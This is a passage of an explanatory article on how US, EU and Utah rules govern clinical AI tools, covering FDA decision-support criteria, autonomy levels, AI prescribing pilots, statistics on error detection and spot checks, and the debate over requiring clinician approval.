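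The FDA defines automation bias much as researchers do, and says it increases when a decision is urgent, because the user has too little time to consider other information. Its guidance cites a 2004 aeronautics conference paper to support this claim. Software for urgent decisions therefore can't meet the fourth criterion. The pathology experiment is consistent with the FDA's claim, since participants gave the AI's estimate somewhat more weight under a countdown.

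But the criterion covers what the software allows clinicians to do, with little about what they actually do. In the FDA's examples of exempt software, the clinician "is expected to have sufficient time" to assess the evidence. A change of metformin dose isn't urgent in the FDA's sense, yet clinicians at NYU Langone spent only about three minutes on each chart. The physicians in the CORA study could read the AI's sources, and still changed some right answers to wrong ones. The guidance says that developers may sometimes need to test usability, but it sets no minimum share of errors that clinicians have to catch.

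### What changed in January 2026

Under the 2022 guidance, software that gave one specific recommendation generally failed the third criterion, so developers had a reason to offer a list of options. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other requirements. Under this approach, called enforcement discretion, the software is still legally a device, and the agency could change its policy. The National Law Review notes that the guidance doesn't explain how the FDA will judge whether only one option is appropriate.

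There was never much evidence that lists protect clinicians, and the radiology experiment with GPT-4's ranked lists hinted at the opposite.

The FDA also moved its discussion of automation bias. JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* reports that the agency no longer considers time pressure and the level of automation under the third criterion, which asks whether software merely supports a clinician, and says this expands what software can do without becoming a device. Both factors now fall under the fourth criterion. Urgent software still has trouble qualifying as a non-device, so the move probably matters less than the new policy on single recommendations. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the guidance is not a fundamental deregulatory shift, and another law firm's analysis, Cooley's *Automation Bias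 and Clinical Practice* (2026), calls the updates incremental.

### A summary, an order and a flag

The guidance contains dozens of examples, which give a fair idea of how the FDA would treat the tools in Joan's story:

| Tool | FDA would probably leave it alone if it | FDA would probably regulate it if it |
|---|---|---|
| Chart summary | summarises notes, lab results and a radiologist's report | interprets the scan itself |
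| Queued order | offers a choice of treatments from a guideline | issues a single treatment when several are reasonable |
| Risk flag | estimates the long-term risk of heart disease | predicts a heart attack or stroke in the next 24 hours |

The FDA lists patient summaries among its examples of exempt software, so Joan's chart summary would probably be exempt, though it fits the fourth criterion less well. The FDA says in its guidance that recommendations should be based on inputs that don't omit material information, and in one example the software alerts the clinician when expected information is missing. Such an alert could have led Joan's doctor to the scanned letter. But the developer could reply that a summary makes no recommendation, and software can report only the gaps it can detect. The FDA doesn't review exempt software, so it would not normally examine this question before a clinic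 started using the tool.

How the queued order is classified depends on who chose the treatment. If the doctor decided to double the metformin and the software wrote it down, the software made no recommendation. If the software proposed the larger dose, the new enforcement policy would not seem to cover it, because the software gave only one option when others existed, such as a different drug. None of the FDA's examples describes an order that AI fills in and leaves one click away from taking effect. The warning Joan needed, about weak kidneys and metformin, is easier to classify because it works in the same way as one of the FDA's exempt examples, software that flags low potassium when a doctor prescribes the heart drug digoxin.

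Joan's kidney flag predicted two years ahead from ordinary test results, much like the heart-risk score in the table. The FDA considers a sepsis alarm a device, and the alarm it describes closely matches the Epic sepsis alerts that hundreds of hospitals have used.

Software can also fail the fourth criterion for non-urgent decisions. In another FDA example, software reads a patient's record and mammogram report and lists options for follow-up. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases and describes its purpose clearly, but the FDA classifies it as a device because clinicians can't tell which information it considered, which variables influenced the result, or whether the developer tested it on separate data. Developers of LLM-based flags may struggle to meet this standard, since a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

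### US rules on transparency and discrimination

Two other federal rules can apply to software whether or not it is a device. HTI-1, a 2024 rule from the US health department, covers federally certified EHRs. From January 2025, a vendor that supplied a predictive tool with its certified EHR had to let users see 31 facts about the tool, such as its intended use, its training data and how well it performed in tests. To reduce the burden on developers, the department proposed removing this requirement in December 2025, so clinics that depend on these disclosures should check whether they still apply. The disclosures can help a clinic choose between products, but Joan's doctor could not have learned from them that her summary was wrong.

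The second rule, under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, prohibits health care providers that receive federal money from discriminating through "patient care decision support tools". Since May 2025 it has also required them to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use race, sex, age, disability or similar factors as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. A model that doesn't use race can still work worse for some groups, so a provider that checked only inputs could overlook a gap like the one in Epic's pediatric sepsis model, which missed a larger share of cases among Black children.

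### The EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which mentions automation bias by name, requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, and override or stop it. Clinics that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. AI counts as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs an independent assessment under EU device law. An AI tool that summarizes charts and has no medical purpose of its own could fall outside this definition.

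The EU's revised timetable moves the start of these duties for medical devices from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. For the systems that the Act lists separately, including those that triage emergency patients, the start moves from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

Being aware of automation bias may do little to prevent it, since flawed advice misled even the trained physicians in the first Lahore trial. In an opinion article, the health technology events company HLTH (2026) also argues that the Act requires a human to be able to override the AI, but clinical workflows leave people unable to use that power. A developer could satisfy Article 14 with a button that rejects an AI suggestion, even if doctors have no time to check whether the suggestion is wrong.

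### Five levels of autonomy

The four FDA criteria sort software into two groups, but a tool that proposes an order is quite different from one that places it. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review of medical AI, makes the same distinction. Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, propose a scale with five levels. It classifies a particular task in a particular workflow, so one product can sit at several levels. The examples below apply their definitions to real systems:

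| Level | What the AI does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| A0, informational support | Presents information | Epic's chart summaries, Duke's Scout |
| A1, advisory support | Recommends | AI Consult at Penda Health, PreA's suggested diagnoses |
| A2, human-confirmed execution | Prepares an action that a person must approve | Carbon Health's queued orders, drafts of portal messages |
| A3, bounded delegated action | Acts within set limits, without approval for each case | Nolla Health's acne prescriptions after the first 100 patients |
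| A4, adaptive autonomous management | Manages care over time and adapts as it goes | No clear example in outpatient clinics |

Another candidate for A3 is UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in 2025. It tells adults with type 2 diabetes how much insulin to take, within targets and limits that a clinician has set, according to Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*.

The two important boundaries on the scale are at A2, where the AI starts to prepare actions that software can carry out, and at A3, where it starts to act without a person approving each case. Liu and Liu require approval at A2 to be explicit, informed and specific to the case. Joan's doctor gave explicit approval for her metformin specifically, but he wasn't informed, because he was looking at an old kidney result. When approvals are routinely uninformed like his, a system classified as A2 works much like A3.

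The scale is a proposal. Its examples show how to classify a system but can't establish that it is safe. Liu and Liu say others still need to test whether different people would assign the same levels. They don't treat higher levels as better, and think A1 or A2 may remain right for many tasks.

Epic's products for clinic visits, including Ergo Visit, mostly sit between A0 and A2. Diaz (2026), in *Epic explores AI agents for routine visits*, reports that the company is also exploring agents that would help health systems manage care and reduce delays in getting appointments. Such an agent might rank above A2, depending on whether a clinician approved each test or prescription before the patient received it.

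### Prescription renewals in Utah

US states decide who may practise medicine, and Utah has an office that can relax those rules for an AI trial. The office needs the consent of the agency that regulates the profession, and each agreement covers one company and one use for up to 12 months, with at most two extensions. For Doctronic, which renews prescriptions, the state made exceptions to its laws on licensing, scope of practice and telehealth prescribing, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program*.

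Doctronic's AI can renew a drug that a clinician has already prescribed. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. In the first phase, a physician reviews every renewal before it reaches the pharmacist. After 250 renewals in a drug class, the AI can send renewals in that class by itself, and physicians review a random sample of about 10%, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

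The original agreement required only 250 renewals in total. The state tightened this requirement and removed two drugs from the list, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Utah's medical licensing board had recommended that the state suspend the pilot immediately. In its April reply, *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce said that physicians were still reviewing every renewal.

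After about three months, neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. When the AI and a physician disagreed, Doctronic's analyses rated the risk as minor to moderate at most. An outside team that deliberately tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* acknowledges that the state had no robust evidence of benefits yet. A physician had authorised every renewal up to that point, so the safety record covers the AI and physicians together and can't show how the AI would perform alone.

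Renewing a prescription can be riskier than it sounds, because the patient's health may have changed since the drug was prescribed. Joan's old dose of metformin became unsafe when her eGFR fell below 30. If she asked an AI to renew it, the outcome would depend on whether its questions covered new medicines and kidney tests, and whether she knew the answers.

### Acne prescriptions without a visit

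On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health started a pilot in which AI also chooses the treatment. Patients photograph their faces and enter their medical history in an app. The software scores the acne, picks one of eight creams or gels and sends the prescription to a pharmacy. The pilot accepts only adults with mild to moderate acne and excludes people who are pregnant or have a weakened immune system, according to Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*. Nolla must report adverse events to the state within 24 hours.

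Oversight decreases in stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it goes out. For the next 400, the AI sends the prescriptions and a physician reviews them weekly afterwards. After that, a physician checks at least 10% of them once a month, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), though Becker's Hospital Review describes this last stage as a weekly sample. Each prescription carries a clinician's name, even when no clinician has seen it.

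The case for starting with acne is that mistakes should usually do little harm, since the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. The app costs about $5 a month, compared with $150 to $300 for a typical dermatologist visit. Zach Boyd, who runs Utah's AI office, told KSL that the state has long waits, high prices and too few health workers (*Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*). John Whyte, who heads the AMA, objects that an AI practising medicine by itself should meet the same high standards as a human, and he doesn't think current systems can.

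Utah can relax only its own rules, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says its agreements don't affect the FDA's authority over products like Nolla's. Nolla's software analyses images and, after the first 100 patients, acts without a professional's review, so it seems to fail at least two of the FDA's criteria for exempting decision support software from regulation as a medical device.

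The FDA is reconsidering its approach to generative AI. In a discussion paper of 18 August 2026, it suggested judging devices, from health risk scores to software that prescribes drugs, by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong output could do. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), it is also considering evaluating devices in a way similar to how hospitals check physicians' credentials, and might accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Public comments closed on 19 October.

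### What 100 cases without an error can show

Both the FDA's idea and the Utah pilots depend on noticing errors in a limited number of cases. Suppose Nolla's AI makes no serious error in its first 100 patients. If its true error rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is:

Chance of no errors in 100 cases = (1 − *p*)^100

With an error rate of 1%, the AI would still have a clean record 37% of the time. With a rate of 3%, it would have one about 5% of the time. Statisticians usually treat 5% as the limit, so 100 clean cases rule out error rates above about 3% but not below. As a shortcut, the highest plausible rate after *n* clean cases is roughly 3 divided by *n*:

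| Cases with no error | Highest plausible error rate |
|---|---|
| 25 | 11% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

This is why Utah's change to the Doctronic agreement mattered. If the original 250 renewals had been spread evenly over ten groups of drugs, physicians would have reviewed 25 in each. They could have found no errors in a group even if its true error rate was 11%.

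Whether 3% is acceptable depends on the harm. It may be tolerable for a cream that could irritate the skin, but it would be far too high for errors like Joan's. Nolla says it tested its AI on more than 10,000 cases before the pilot. A test that large could provide evidence of a much lower error rate, but KSL reports no results from it, and the photos patients take at home may be harder to assess than those in a test set.

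The calculation also assumes that the reviewing physicians notice every error. Legion Health, another company with a renewal pilot in Utah, has to reach more than 98% agreement with physicians on its first 250 renewals and more than 99% on the next 1,000, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Suppose the AI is wrong in 10 of the first 250 cases, and reviewers catch a third of the errors, as the physicians in the simulation with flawed message drafts did. They would object to about three renewals and approve the other 247. Agreement would be 98.8%, so the AI would pass the first stage despite being wrong in 4% of cases.

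Automation bias can therefore inflate the score used to decide whether the AI still needs approval. A reviewer who approved everything would give the AI 100%. The state could prevent this by having some physicians decide from the patient's information before they see the AI's choice, or by planting errors in the review queue and measuring how many the reviewers catch.

### What spot checks can find

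Suppose that, in its last stage, an AI writes 1,000 prescriptions a month, 5 of them are wrong, and a physician reviews a random 100. The sample has about a 41% chance of including at least one wrong prescription, so in most months the reviewer would find no errors. If a faulty update raised the number of wrong prescriptions to 50, the sample would contain about five on average and almost certainly at least one.

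Spot checks are therefore good at detecting a big deterioration in performance but often miss rare errors. They also do little for the individual patient, because nine in ten wrong prescriptions would never reach a reviewer, and by the time a monthly check found one of the others, the patient might have been using the drug for four weeks. That delay may be acceptable for acne, but it could seriously harm a patient with failing kidneys. Companies can improve their chances of catching harmful errors by sampling more heavily where errors are more likely or more serious, such as among patients who take many medicines.

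### Should a clinician approve everything?

Those who want AI to act alone argue that requiring a clinician's approval often adds delay but little safety. HLTH calls extra sign-offs by overloaded clinicians "approval theatre". *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (Jia, Evans and Porter, 2025) argues that requiring a human in every case strains staff and limits what AI can contribute, and would let AI act alone in defined cases. A viewpoint in *JAMA* goes much further, predicting that AI alone will probably provide better care than physicians, whether or not they use AI, in tasks that depend on reasoning. The viewpoint's writers include the chief executive of an AI health company and a venture capitalist, according to TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress*.

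Some evidence supports this view. Hindustan Times describes a 2026 study in which an autonomous system, CORA, reached the right diagnosis in 87.8% of 311 simulated cases, compared with 78.1% for physicians. Physicians with CORA also did worse than CORA alone. But the AI and the physicians generally worked from the same information in those experiments. In a clinic, the physician may know something that isn't in the record, or can ask the patient.

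The main argument for keeping a clinician's approval is that it is the last chance to stop an error before it reaches the patient. Even a quick look can help. Suppose an AI handles 10,000 prescription renewals and gets 50 wrong. A physician who glances at each one for ten seconds and catches a tenth of the errors would spend 28 hours to stop five of them. A physician who spends two minutes on each and catches nine tenths would spend 333 hours to stop 45. The time per error caught is similar, roughly six or seven hours. But the quick look lets 45 errors through while the patient, the pharmacist and the regulator all believe that a physician has checked the renewals.

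Regulators have not settled how much checking is enough. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* finds that existing frameworks don't define how oversight should change as AI becomes more autonomous, or what level of review is still meaningful. The AMA wrote in its October framework, which Kallur quotes, that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence". Utah's office says it is less willing to test an AI when a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo. Together these rules are sensible, provided the evidence comes from reviewers who catch errors.

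They would also lead to different decisions about the two suggestions that Joan's doctor received. A larger dose of metformin can do serious harm, so it needs approval from someone who has just seen a current kidney result. A repeat blood test is cheap and carries little risk. If the software could have ordered that test itself, most of the patients it flagged would have had an unnecessary blood draw, but Joan would have had her kidneys checked even though her doctor closed the flag.
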